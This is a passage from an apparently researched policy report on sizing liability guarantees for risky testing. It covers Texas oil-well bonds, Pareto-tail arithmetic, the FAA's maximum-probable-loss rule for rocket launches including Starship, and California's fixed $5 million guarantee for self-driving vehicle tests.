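|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower estimates that the requirement raised the share of firms leaving that year by about 5 to 7 percentage points. A comparison with producers in Louisiana gives a similar figure of 7.5 points. The requirement had no measurable effect on the largest firms, which could already pay for most of the harm they might do.

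Among firms that stayed, the smallest 80% cut production by about 5% on average, but the 2015 thesis found no such fall among the largest 20%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. Shavell's model predicts these changes when companies have to pay for more of the risk they create.

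The environmental record improved too. Small firms that left the industry abandoned about 0.09 wells for each lease they had operated before the requirement, and about 0.03 afterwards. Across the state, departing firms went from orphaning about 16 wells a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about a third among the smallest 80% of firms but did not change meaningfully among large firms, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study.

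Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The estimate is 51% with Louisiana as the comparison. Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual firms, so this result covers small and large firms together.

The evidence on violations and blowouts is weaker than the evidence on exits and production, because it comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the law passed. Something else could have changed in Texas at the same time, though Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules and found none likely to explain the improvement.

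Driving out the worst firms accounts for part of the improvement, but most of it seems to have come from the remaining firms becoming more careful. In the 2015 version of the paper, violations per well fell by 19% overall and by 16% among firms that stayed, while blowouts fell by 67% overall and by 62% among firms that stayed.

The bonds still covered at most a few thousand dollars per well, while a bad blowout can cost tens of millions. Boomhower could measure their effect because Texas had thousands of producers and a steady stream of abandoned wells and violations. The Michigan study also drew on thousands of leaks.

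The same method could not measure a guarantee's effect on rare disasters, because ten years of records would probably contain none even without the guarantee.

Individual disasters provide only limited evidence of how insurance affects safety. In 2013 a train carrying crude oil derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and causing an estimated $200 million of damage. The railway had $25 million of liability insurance and went bankrupt. Its insurer was liable for only an eighth of the damage, but we do not know whether an insurer liable for more would have prevented the accident.

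### Net worth that disappears in a disaster

A self-insured company pays no premium and bears every loss it can afford, so it has a stronger incentive to take care than a company whose insurer cannot observe how careful it is. But nobody outside the self-insured company has staked money on the test going well. A captive insurer does not change this, because the company owns it and bears its losses. One proposal for frontier AI developers would ban captives.

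Regulators usually decide whether a company may self-insure by looking at its net worth, which is the value of everything it owns minus its debts. California does this for self-driving cars. Suppose a company has $300 million in cash, $700 million of equipment and $1 billion of software, brands and other intangible assets, and owes lenders $1 billion. Its net worth is $1 billion, so it would meet a $1 billion minimum.

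The company then causes a disaster that does $1 billion of harm. Customers leave, the regulator halts the company's operations, the intangible assets become worthless and the equipment sells for $300 million. The company now has $600 million to pay $2 billion of claims. If victims and lenders have equal rights, the victims receive $300 million. If the lenders have first claim on everything the company owns, the victims receive nothing.

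Giving victims priority over lenders would help only if the firm still has assets. Regulators pursuing bankrupt oil and gas firms for clean-up costs may be "first in line when there is nothing there", as an analyst put it in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms*.

The owners in this example still lose their $1 billion, which gives them a reason to prevent the disaster even though little of the money reaches the victims. That reason weakens if they can take money out of the company after it passes the test, such as by paying themselves dividends. A regulator who checks the accounts once a year may not notice in time.

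A company can also pass the risk to someone with less money. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be sealed. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. The buyer may be unable to pay this even if the seller easily could. To prevent this, a regulator could keep the seller responsible until the buyer provides its own guarantee.

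## Calculating the amount from the chance of extreme losses

Whatever form a guarantee takes, its amount depends on how much of the potential loss the regulator wants it to cover. A modest aim is to cover a typical loss. A regulator could instead aim to cover all but very unlikely losses, or to leave only a small share of the expected loss unpaid. These aims lead to similar amounts when most losses are of similar size, but the amounts can differ by a factor of several hundred thousand when a few disasters cause most of the harm.

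### Three targets

Suppose a test causes an incident. Call the loss *L* and the guarantee amount *G*. P stands for probability, and E for the expected value, which is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The targets are then:

- to cover a typical loss, choose *G* so that P(*L* ≤ *G*) = 1/2
- to cover losses up to a chosen probability *q*, choose the smallest *G* for which P(*L* > *G*) ≤ *q*
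- to leave only a chosen share *s* unpaid, choose *G* so that E[max(*L* − *G*, 0)] / E[*L*] = *s*

The typical loss here is the median, so half of all incidents cost more. The expression max(*L* − *G*, 0) is the part of a loss above the guarantee, or zero if the guarantee covers the whole loss.

A regulator can estimate the median from a modest number of ordinary claims. To cover losses up to a chosen probability, it also has to know how likely large losses are, but not how large they can get, because a loss of twice the guarantee and a loss of a thousand times the guarantee both count as losses above it. The unpaid share depends on the full size of every possible loss, so it is the hardest to estimate and the closest to what victims care about. It also matters for safety because, if a company has no assets beyond its guarantee, the unpaid share is the part of the expected harm that neither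 the company nor its insurer has a financial reason to prevent.

A regulator that chooses a probability must also decide what it applies to, such as a single test or a year of testing. Suppose one test in 1,000 causes an incident and the guarantee covers 99% of incidents in full. The chance of a loss above the guarantee is then 1 in 100,000 per test, but 1 in 1,000 per year for a company that runs 100 tests a year. The unpaid share of losses is the same for one test as for a year of tests, because more tests raise the unpaid loss and the total loss in the same proportion.

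### An example with a heavy tail

Analysts often describe very uneven losses with a Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it for incomes. In this distribution, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is:

P(*L* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the exponent, which determines how quickly large losses become rare. A smaller exponent makes large losses more likely. In this invented example, *m* is $1 million and *a* is 1.2, so a loss above $10 million is about one-sixteenth as likely as a loss above $1 million, and a loss above $100 million is about one-sixteenth as likely as one above $10 million.

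The median loss is *m* × 2^(1/*a*), or about $1.8 million. The average is *am*/(*a* − 1), or $6 million, because a few huge losses raise it. A $5 million guarantee is nearly three times the median and covers about 86% of incidents in full.

To find the unpaid share, we can add up, for every dollar above *G*, the chance that the loss reaches that dollar. The total is the expected loss above the guarantee:

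∫ (*m*/*x*)^*a* d*x*, from *G* to infinity = *m*^*a* × *G*^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1)

Dividing this by the average loss, *am*/(*a* − 1), gives the unpaid share for any guarantee of at least *m*:

*s* = (*G*/*m*)^(1−*a*) / *a*

A $5 million guarantee fully covers six incidents out of seven but leaves 5^(−0.2)/1.2, or about 60%, of the expected loss unpaid. Raising it to $500 million fully covers about 99.9% of incidents but leaves 24% of the expected loss unpaid.

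| Guarantee amount | Incidents that exceed it | Expected loss left unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 million (the median) | 1 in 2 | 74% |
| $5 million | 1 in 7 | 60% |
| $46 million | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| $500 million | 1 in 1,700 | 24% |
| $40 billion | 1 in 330,000 | 10% |
| $1.3 trillion | 1 in 21 million | 5% |

Rearranging the formulas gives the guarantee needed to meet a given target. If the probability of a loss exceeding the guarantee is to be *q*, the guarantee must be *m* × *q*^(−1/*a*). If a share *s* is to be left unpaid, it must be *m* × (*as*)^(−1/(*a*−1)). With an exponent of 1.2, halving the unpaid share requires a guarantee 32 times as large. Leaving only 5% unpaid requires about $1.3 trillion, which no company could guarantee.

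These results depend heavily on the exponent:

| Exponent | Incidents above $5 million | Unpaid share with $5 million | Unpaid share with $500 million | Guarantee that leaves 5% unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 10% | 0.1% | $10 million |
| 1.5 | 9% | 30% | 3% | $178 million |
| 1.2 | 14% | 60% | 24% | $1.3 trillion |
| 1.1 | 17% | 77% | 49% | about $4 million trillion |

When the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the share of incidents with losses above $5 million rises only from 9% to 14%, but the guarantee needed to cover all but 5% of expected losses becomes about 7,000 times as large.

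### An exponent of 1 or less

If the exponent is exactly 1, losses between $1 million and $10 million add about $2.3 million to the expected loss per incident. Every further tenfold range, such as $10 million to $100 million, adds the same amount, so the expected loss is infinite. If the exponent is below 1, each range adds more than the one before. In both cases the formula for the unpaid share no longer applies, and any finite guarantee leaves an infinite expected loss unpaid.

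Real losses have a limit, since an accident cannot destroy more than exists, but the answer depends on the limit the analyst chooses. With an exponent of 1, a $500 million guarantee leaves 51% of the expected loss unpaid if the limit is $1 trillion, and 63% if it is $100 trillion.

The limit on possible losses matters even when the expected loss is finite. In the main example, where the exponent is 1.2, assuming that no loss can exceed $1 trillion reduces the guarantee that leaves 5% of the expected loss unpaid from $1.3 trillion to about $40 billion. A regulator aiming for that 5% would therefore have to defend a guess about the largest possible loss.

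A regulator can avoid this problem by choosing what share of incidents the guarantee should cover in full. With an exponent of 1, a guarantee of $1 billion covers all but one incident in 1,000, whatever the limit on losses. This target is practical only because it ignores how bad the remaining incidents are.

### Why test results cannot settle the exponent

The usual estimate of the exponent *a* is the number of incidents, *n*, divided by the sum of ln(*L*/*m*) over all of them. Its standard error is about *a*/√*n*. If the true exponent is 1.2 and a test programme has had 20 incidents, the 95% range is roughly 0.7 to 1.7. A guarantee of about $34 million would leave 5% of expected losses unpaid if the exponent were 1.7, but no finite guarantee would be enough to do this if it were 0.7. Narrowing the range to 0.1 either side would take about 550 incidents, and a regulator should stop a test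 programme long before then.

Even a record of 550 incidents might be misleading, because small and large losses can have different causes. Data on scraped bumpers, for example, is little help in estimating the damage from a truck hitting a fuel depot. The calculation assumes that one formula describes both small and large losses, and we cannot test that assumption using a record without any disasters.

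A clean record is as weak a guide to the rate of disasters here as it was for California's 50,000 test miles. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. If *n* independent trials pass without a disaster, the rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. This is because, if each trial has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*.

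After 300 clean tests, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 1% per test. If the disaster would cost $10 billion, the expected loss could be between almost nothing and $100 million per test. Lowering the upper limit on the chance of disaster to one in ten million would take 30 million clean tests. The rule also assumes that every test is alike, but companies test to find faults and change the design. If a company rebuilds its machine after the 200th of 300 tests, then strictly speaking only the last 100 are tests of the new machine.

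### Scenarios and expert estimates

Analysts can instead list the ways in which a test could go wrong, estimate the probability and cost of each, and combine the results. This lets them use evidence from parts of the problem that they understand well. For example, engineers can estimate the chance that a rocket will hit a village from how often similar engines fail, how debris falls and how many people live along the route, even if that rocket has never hit one.

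Here is an invented rocket test with three possible accidents. Each casualty, meaning a death or serious injury, counts as a $3 million loss.

| Accident | Chance per launch | Casualties | Loss | Chance of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debris hits a fishing boat | 1 in 500,000 | 4 | $12 million | 1 in 450,000 |
| Debris hits a village | 1 in 5 million | 50 | $150 million | 1 in 4.5 million |
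| Debris brings down an airliner | 1 in 50 million | 250 | $750 million | 1 in 50 million |

If the regulator wants to cover every loss with a chance of at least one in ten million, the guarantee is $150 million. The expected loss is $69 per launch, and this guarantee leaves about 17% of it unpaid. If the regulator relaxes the threshold to one in a million, the guarantee falls to $12 million and leaves 61% of the expected loss unpaid.

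Suppose the rarest accident costs $100 billion instead of $750 million. With a threshold of one in ten million, the guarantee is still $150 million, but it leaves 97% of the expected loss unpaid. A regulator couldn't distinguish the two rockets by the guarantee amount alone.

The worst error in such a list is to omit an accident that nobody thought of, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Analysts can also underestimate the risk by treating safeguards as independent. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 tests and are independent, all three will fail together about once in a million tests. But if a power cut disables all of them once in 1,000 tests, the true chance is about 1 in 1,000.

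When a calculated probability is very small, analysts also have to allow for mistakes in the calculation. Suppose they calculate a probability of 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they made a serious error and the real figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then about 1 in 900,000, or 11 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible error.

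Regulators have to ask experts for estimates where engineers have no physical model, and loss estimates for AI disasters rely heavily on such judgement. Suppose five experts put the chance of a $10 billion disaster in a test at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The expected loss per test is $100,000 using the median estimate and $2.2 million using the average. Nearly all of the higher figure comes from the most worried expert's estimate. The average is the right figure if each expert is equally likely to be right, but there is no good way to check whether they are. Someone who estimates the chance of an unprecedented disaster may never find out how good the estimate was, unlike a weather forecaster, who learns from thousands of forecasts.

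Scenarios and expert estimates are still better than a figure based on ordinary accidents, because they at least make the regulator consider large losses. They work best where physics limits what can happen, as it does for falling debris.

### How the United States sets the amount for a rocket launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses US rocket launches, uses simulated accidents to calculate a guarantee amount for each launch. The US nuclear regulator instead applies a simple formula to test reactors. The launch rule is Part 440 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* gives its text as of August 2026.

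The FAA has to determine the "maximum probable loss", the greatest loss from injury or property damage that it can reasonably expect a launch to cause. For harm to the public, a loss counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For government property and for government staff involved in the launch, the threshold is one in 100,000, which means a smaller guarantee for the same risk. The FAA has justified the higher threshold partly by arguing that government staff have accepted more danger than the public has.

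This is the target of covering losses up to a chosen probability, with *q* fixed by regulation and applied to each launch. An overview that the FAA gave to an industry committee in July 2023 describes how it finds the amount. FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), the committee's report, reprints it. The main steps are:

1. List every feasible accident, with the rocket's path, the spread of debris and the probability of each case.
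2. Map the people and buildings that debris could hit, with separate estimates for people indoors and outdoors.
3. Use physical models to estimate casualties and property damage, and count $3 million for each casualty.
4. Simulate a large number of accidents at random, which produces a curve of losses against their probability.
5. Read off the loss at one in ten million for the public and at one in 100,000 for the government.

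The FAA makes this calculation separately for ground work and for the flight. It does not always run the full simulation, and for some launches it needs only the chance that debris hits a particular building. Casualties determine about 80% of the public-liability amounts for flights and almost all of those for ground work, so the $3 million figure has a large effect on the result.

The guarantee can be smaller than the calculated loss because the company never has to guarantee more than $500 million for harm to the public or $100 million for government property. If insurers around the world will not sell that much cover at a reasonable cost, the ceiling is whatever they will sell. These ceilings are based on what the industry can afford and what insurers offer, not on the possible harm. The committee said that amounts are often around $100 million and that most of the industry could probably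 not obtain $300 million to $400 million of cover.

Most companies meet the requirement with insurance, though the FAA accepts other proof that a company can pay. The rule closes several gaps that can leave victims unpaid under an ordinary policy. The insurer must pay even if the launch company goes bankrupt, breaks the terms of the policy or stops paying its premium. A policy may have a deductible only if the company has set the money aside. For an orbital launch, cover must last until at least 30 days after ignition or payload separation, whichever is later. That is long enough for a falling rocket, but a test whose harm might appear years later would need much longer cover.

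### The government's conditional promise

If claims from the public exceed the required insurance, the federal government may pay the next layer. This layer is $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since January 1989 (eCFR). GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (March 2017) put it at up to $3.1 billion in 2017 dollars. Above that, the company has to pay again (SpacePolicyOnline, *GAO Wants FAA To Update Method for Calculating Liability Insurance Requirements*).

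Suppose a launch with $500 million of insurance does $4 billion of harm to the public. The insurers pay $500 million, the government may pay up to $3.1 billion, and the company owes the remaining $400 million. If the government pays nothing, the company owes $3.5 billion.

The government might pay nothing despite its promise, because the FAA must first draw up a compensation plan, the President must submit it, and Congress must approve it and provide the money. The government also will not pay on behalf of a party whose wilful misconduct caused the harm. GAO found in 2012 that no claim from the public had ever exceeded a launch company's insurance, so nobody knows how quickly Congress would act.

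The promise also has an expiry date, which SpaceNews reported the annual defence bill would extend from September 2025 to September 2028. The current statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *National and Commercial Space Programs*, applies only to licences for which the FAA receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. A launch after that date can still qualify if the FAA received the complete application in time.

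Flights under a permit do not qualify. The FAA issues permits for reusable vehicles that do not reach orbit. A company that flies under one must still guarantee its maximum probable loss, and it remains liable for everything above that amount.

The government also bears damage to its own property above the required insurance, unless the company caused it by wilful misconduct.

### Starship

The calculated loss for SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, reached the ceiling. FAA's *Commercial Space Transportation License* (2024), issued for the third test flight of the full rocket, required $500 million of liability insurance for the flight and $48 million for the ground work before it. Earlier prototypes, which made short flights without reaching space, had needed $198 million for the flight and $300 million for the ground work, according to Business Insurance's *SpaceX insurance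 skyrockets*.

The FAA can require at most $500 million, so the licence would have required the same amount whether the agency had calculated a loss of $500 million or $5 billion. Zafar reported in *SpaceX Gets FAA Starship Flight 9 Approval* that the ninth flight again needed $500 million, although its danger zone was 1,600 nautical miles long, almost twice the eighth flight's 885.

The danger zone had grown after Starship exploded on two test flights in a row in early 2025, scattering debris through busy airspace. The FAA had predicted "minor or minimal" disruption to air traffic. In *We're Too Close to the Debris*, Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) used flight data to trace how airliners scrambled to avoid the debris. One pilot, running low on fuel, declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through a designated debris zone to reach an airport.

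None of the airliners crashed. At $3 million per casualty, the loss of those 283 passengers would have been $849 million, excluding the crew and the aircraft. The insurance would have covered less than 60% of that. We cannot tell from this whether the FAA misjudged the risk, because a near miss does not establish how likely a crash was.

The yearly chance of a loss above the guarantee also rises with the number of launches. FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site* describes a proposal the agency announced in October 2026 for up to 456 Starship launches a year from Texas. An earlier review covered up to 25. If each launch has a one in ten million chance of a loss above its guarantee, the yearly chance is 1 in 400,000 with 25 launches and about 1 in 22,000 with 456. For Starship the true chance may be higher, because the ceiling can keep the guarantee below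 the loss that has a one in ten million chance of being exceeded.

### Criticism of the method and the FAA's replies

The FAA chose a threshold of one in ten million for the public because it thought Congress could not have wanted launch companies to need no liability insurance. When it proposed the rule in 1996, it estimated that a launch from a federal site had at most about a one in a million chance of injuring a member of the public. At a threshold of one in a million, the maximum probable loss would therefore have been zero, and companies would have needed no insurance. The FAA did not base the threshold on claims data or on a judgement about how much risk the government should bear.

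The FAA's committee, whose members came mostly from launch companies, insurers and trade groups, objected to this history and recommended a threshold of one in a million. It pointed out that the FAA no longer expects the looser threshold to reduce the typical requirement to almost nothing, and that the safety rules already limit the risk to any one person to one in a million.

The comparison with the safety limit is weak, as the committee partly acknowledged. The safety limit concerns the chance that a particular person is harmed, while the insurance threshold concerns the chance that total losses exceed a given amount. A launch can be very safe for each of a million people along its route and still have a noticeable chance of hitting some of them.

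The committee also relied on the industry's record of about 1,000 US launches since 1986 without an injury to an uninvolved member of the public. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with an injury rate as high as 3 in 1,000 launches, which is 3,000 times the committee's preferred threshold. The record therefore cannot show whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million. Only the simulations can do that, and outsiders have trouble checking them. The committee complained that the FAA had refused it full access to the reports by the contractor that extended its simulation tool.

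GAO, the congressional watchdog, has worried more about the government's share of the risk. In 2012 it criticised the FAA for using a single dollar figure for casualties when newer models could produce a range of losses from many possible accidents. The FAA replied that it believed its approach was conservative, meaning that it tended to overstate losses. The FAA's *CSLCA Section102 Report to Congress* (2021) says that in April 2015 the agency replaced its old "overlay method" with a "more technically valid" one that calculates a risk profile. GAO dates the new casualty simulations to April 2016 and found that they tended to reduce the insurance requirement, because the old method had assumed an unrealistic accident with too many casualties.

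The value assigned to a casualty did not change. According to a 2017 GAO report, the FAA had used $3 million since 1988, which was probably too low. Comparisons in the committee's report include an average of $5.2 million for a death in a small-aircraft accident and a government estimate of $7.5 million for the value of a life. Because casualties account for most of the calculated loss, using these figures might raise a $100 million requirement to roughly $170 million or $250 million, while Starship's requirement would stay at $500 million.

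The Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, agreed that the casualty figure needed an update. In 2018 the FAA planned to change it by regulation, but postponed this because of other priorities. By January 2021 officials and an industry advisory group had settled on $5 million, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* (2018), which GAO has updated with the agency's replies. Three years later the FAA's committee recommended keeping $3 million. It argued that the calculated losses would be conservative even at its preferred threshold of one in a million, and that a higher figure would raise premiums and make insurance harder to get. It also noted that the figure has to account for injuries as well as deaths.

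The 2018 report also criticised the FAA for changing its method without reconsidering the thresholds. A more accurate simulation can raise or lower the estimated loss at the one-in-ten-million threshold, which shifts risk between companies and the government without anyone deciding that it should. GAO concluded that the FAA could not be sure whether companies were buying too much insurance or the government was carrying too much risk. The department accepted the report's four recommendations, and officials blamed the gaps on a lack of resources and data.

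In May 2026 the FAA told GAO that it had finished one of the four tasks by choosing a preferred simulation tool for all launches. GAO still lists the other three as open, including the review of the thresholds. The August 2026 text of the rule keeps both thresholds and both ceilings. It adjusts the government's layer for inflation but not the $500 million ceiling on a company's guarantee, so the company's part of the cover shrinks in real terms every year.

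## Self-driving vehicles: a fixed $5 million

California requires the same $5 million guarantee from every company that tests self-driving vehicles, whereas the FAA calculates a separate amount for each rocket launch. The figure comes from a 2012 law, section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, which LegiScan reproduces in the text of a later bill. The law applies to manufacturers, including companies that install their own driving systems in cars made by others.

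### One sum for the whole company

The test-permit rule in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which took effect in 2026, requires a manufacturer to prove it can pay "a judgment or judgments" of $5 million. The $5 million is therefore one total for the company, regardless of the number of vehicles or crashes.

Unlike the guarantee, the permit fee rises with the size of the fleet. A company pays $3,600 for up to 10 vehicles and 20 test drivers, then $50 for each further group of the same size. A company with 1,000 cars would pay $8,550 in fees and still guarantee $5 million, which is $5,000 per car, compared with $500,000 per car for a company with 10. The per-car amount matters little while crashes happen one at a time, because the whole sum is available to each victim until earlier judgments have used it up, but it matters a great deal if many cars crash at once.

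The original test rules, which California DMV (2014) wrote to carry out the law, required the $5 million guarantee in addition to any other insurance a company must have. Since January 2025, that insurance has had to cover at least $30,000 for one injured person and $60,000 for all the injuries in an accident for an ordinary car in California.

The deployment half of California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company that moves from testing to commercial service to provide a second guarantee in addition to the first. A company that uses bonds needs two of $5 million each. A company that self-insures faces the same net-worth test in both applications, and neither section explicitly requires a company that both tests and deploys to be worth $10 million. It may therefore be able to count the same assets toward both guarantees, and a disaster could wipe them out. Under the California Code of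 Regulations, the DMV refuses a certificate to a company with an unpaid final judgment from a vehicle collision, but by then at least one victim has already gone unpaid.

### Where the figure came from

The $5 million figure appeared first in Florida. In February 2012, *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* (2012), a staff analysis for the Florida House of Representatives, described a bill that required testers to show $5 million in insurance, a surety bond or self-insurance. The analysis contained no calculation or reason for the amount.

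By 19 June, California's bill included the same sum and the same three forms of proof. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis SB 1298* (2012) mentioned Florida's new law, so California probably copied the figure, though the analysis gave no source for it. The analysis included crash data, such as more than 2,700 traffic deaths in California in 2010, but did not use them to estimate what a test might cost its victims.

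Two further analyses in August also left the sum unexplained. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis SB 1298* (2012) estimated that writing the regulations would cost the DMV more than $150,000, but did not estimate crash losses. Carmakers opposed the bill because they feared lawsuits over cars that other companies had modified. Privacy groups worried about the data the cars would collect. Both disputes were still open when the California State Assembly's *Bill Analysis SB 1298* (2012) appeared in late August, and nobody on record had objected to the $5 million as too high or too low. The governor signed the bill on 25 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012).

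In its 2012 law, the legislature set the $5 million guarantee for tests with a driver in the seat who watches the road and can take over immediately. The Transportation Committee had suggested removing the parts of the bill that might allow cars without drivers. The DMV now also issues permits for driverless tests, which require the same $5 million guarantee.

Inflation has reduced what the guarantee can pay for, and the law has no provision for adjusting the $5 million. The US consumer price index rose 40% between September 2012 and September 2025, from 231.4 to 324.8. By then California would have needed to require about $7 million to match the original sum, and prices have risen further since.

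Florida's legislature, by contrast, dropped both the $5 million requirement and the rule that a human operator must be in the vehicle in 2016, according to Fisher Phillips' *Florida Law Creates Opportunity for AVs*.

### The 2026 rules and heavy trucks

California's regulations of 28 April 2026 changed much about testing but kept the guarantee at $5 million. The DMV's only edit to the paragraph that sets out the amount was to delete the word "with", which California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes as "not a substantive change". The DMV's list of amendments does not include the sections on the bond and the self-insurance certificate. Lowering the amount would take a new law because it is in the statute. The DMV might be able to require more, since the statute lets it add requirements that it considers necessary for safe operation, but it has not tried.

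The new rules allow trucks of 10,001 pounds or more but don't require a separate guarantee for them. Instead, the DMV controls the risk from trucks through mileage requirements and route restrictions. Before a company can run driverless trucks commercially, it must complete at least a million test miles, 200,000 of them in California, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Driverless trucks must use routes that are legal for their size and mostly stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

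The DMV also bars some of the vehicles and loads that could do the most damage. Self-driving trucks may not carry bulk liquids in tankers, oversize loads, or hazardous materials that require a warning placard. Heavy vehicles may not carry the public either, except for small buses of up to 15 people that a public body or university runs or helps to run. These exclusions probably do more to prevent the worst truck accidents than a modest increase in the guarantee would. They rule out a fire in a self-driving fuel tanker, but a self-driving truck could still hit a full bus.

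Anyone testing self-driving trucks must also carry any other insurance the law requires, and the federal minimum for most interstate freight carriers is $750,000. Congress set that figure in 1980, so it has lost far more of its value than California's has.

### What crashes have cost

The best-known death in a self-driving test happened in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. The test driver was looking at her phone. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum, so it is unknown whether $5 million would have been enough. Uber was worth tens of billions of dollars and could have paid without any guarantee.

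Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was already running a commercial robotaxi service in San Francisco when one of its cars injured a pedestrian in October 2023. A human driver hit her first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The press reported a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. That is around twice California's $5 million guarantee for one injured person, and GM's money made up the difference.

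Juries have awarded much more in cases that did not involve tests or driverless cars. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a customer was using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. The crash killed a young woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury valued their losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, or about $43 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company and which some states do not allow insurers to cover. The $129 million is the more useful figure for sizing a guarantee because it is the jury's estimate of the harm from one crash with two victims.

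Verdicts against trucking companies can be as large, but some are overturned. In 2018 a Texas jury awarded about $90 million against Werner Enterprises over a crash that killed a boy and paralysed his sister after their pickup slid across an icy highway into the path of a Werner truck. Interest had raised the sum above $100 million by 2025, when the Texas Supreme Court overturned the judgment, ruling that the truck driver had not legally caused the accident. The American Transportation Research Institute, which the trucking industry funds, found that the average size of verdicts above $1 million in its sample of truck cases rose from $2.3 million in 2010 to $22.3 million in 2018. If that trend is even roughly right, a guarantee tied to consumer prices would fall behind court awards.

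Ordinary claims point the other way. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and the robotaxi company Waymo compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driverless operation with claims against human drivers. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. Waymo staff co-wrote the study, but the gap in injury claims is too large to be luck, since with two claims observed, the 95% range for the expected number only reaches about seven.

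The study is much less informative about severe accidents. US driving results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about a 74% chance of covering the same 25.3 million miles without a death. If self-driving cars avoid most ordinary crashes, rare disasters will make up a larger share of the remaining harm.

### One fault in many vehicles

A software fault may be present in every car that runs the same version, whereas a drunk driver controls only one car. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct how they behaved after a collision. Any of them might have dragged a pedestrian in the same circumstances, but those circumstances were unusual, so the fault appeared only once. A fault that an ordinary event could trigger, such as a change of date or a faulty map update, might affect hundreds of cars within minutes.

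Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and expects one serious crash a year, with each crash costing $3 million. In the first case, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing each year, independently of the others. In the second, crashes happen only when a bad update makes 100 cars crash together, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. The company has no money beyond its $5 million guarantee, which is available in full every year.

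| | Separate crashes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Largest loss likely at least once in 1,000 years | $15 million | $300 million |
| Share of expected loss that $5 million leaves unpaid | 19% | 98% |

An insurer that looked only at the average would charge the same for both fleets. The fleets' crash records would not help it much either, because the second fleet has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a crash. The Pareto example has the same problem, but here it arises even though no crash costs more than $3 million.

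A hacker could have the same effect as a bad update. In 2015 security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Victims of such an attack might find it hard to collect compensation. A court might decide that a company with reasonable security was not responsible for a criminal's acts, in which case its bond would pay nothing. Liability policies may also exclude cyber-attacks.

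No self-driving fleet has yet had a mass crash. The closest events have been mass stoppages, as in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped at junctions around the city. Companies can reduce the risk of a mass crash by sending updates to a few cars first, and by making cars stop safely when they lose contact or detect a fault.

California's new rules deal with some of this risk directly. A company's safety case must describe how it manages cybersecurity. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet for safety reasons, and it now records the software version of each test vehicle to track risks by version. The agency acknowledges that versions change often and that the record is only "a marker in time". None of this information affects the guarantee amount.

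### Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany set their limits for each accident. Neither country designed these rules specifically for tests.

| | Injury and death | Property damage | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $5 million, shared with property damage | Included in the $5 million | All judgments against one manufacturer |
| Britain | No limit | £1.2 million | Compulsory insurance for each accident |
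| Germany | €10 million | €2 million | The owner's strict liability for each accident |

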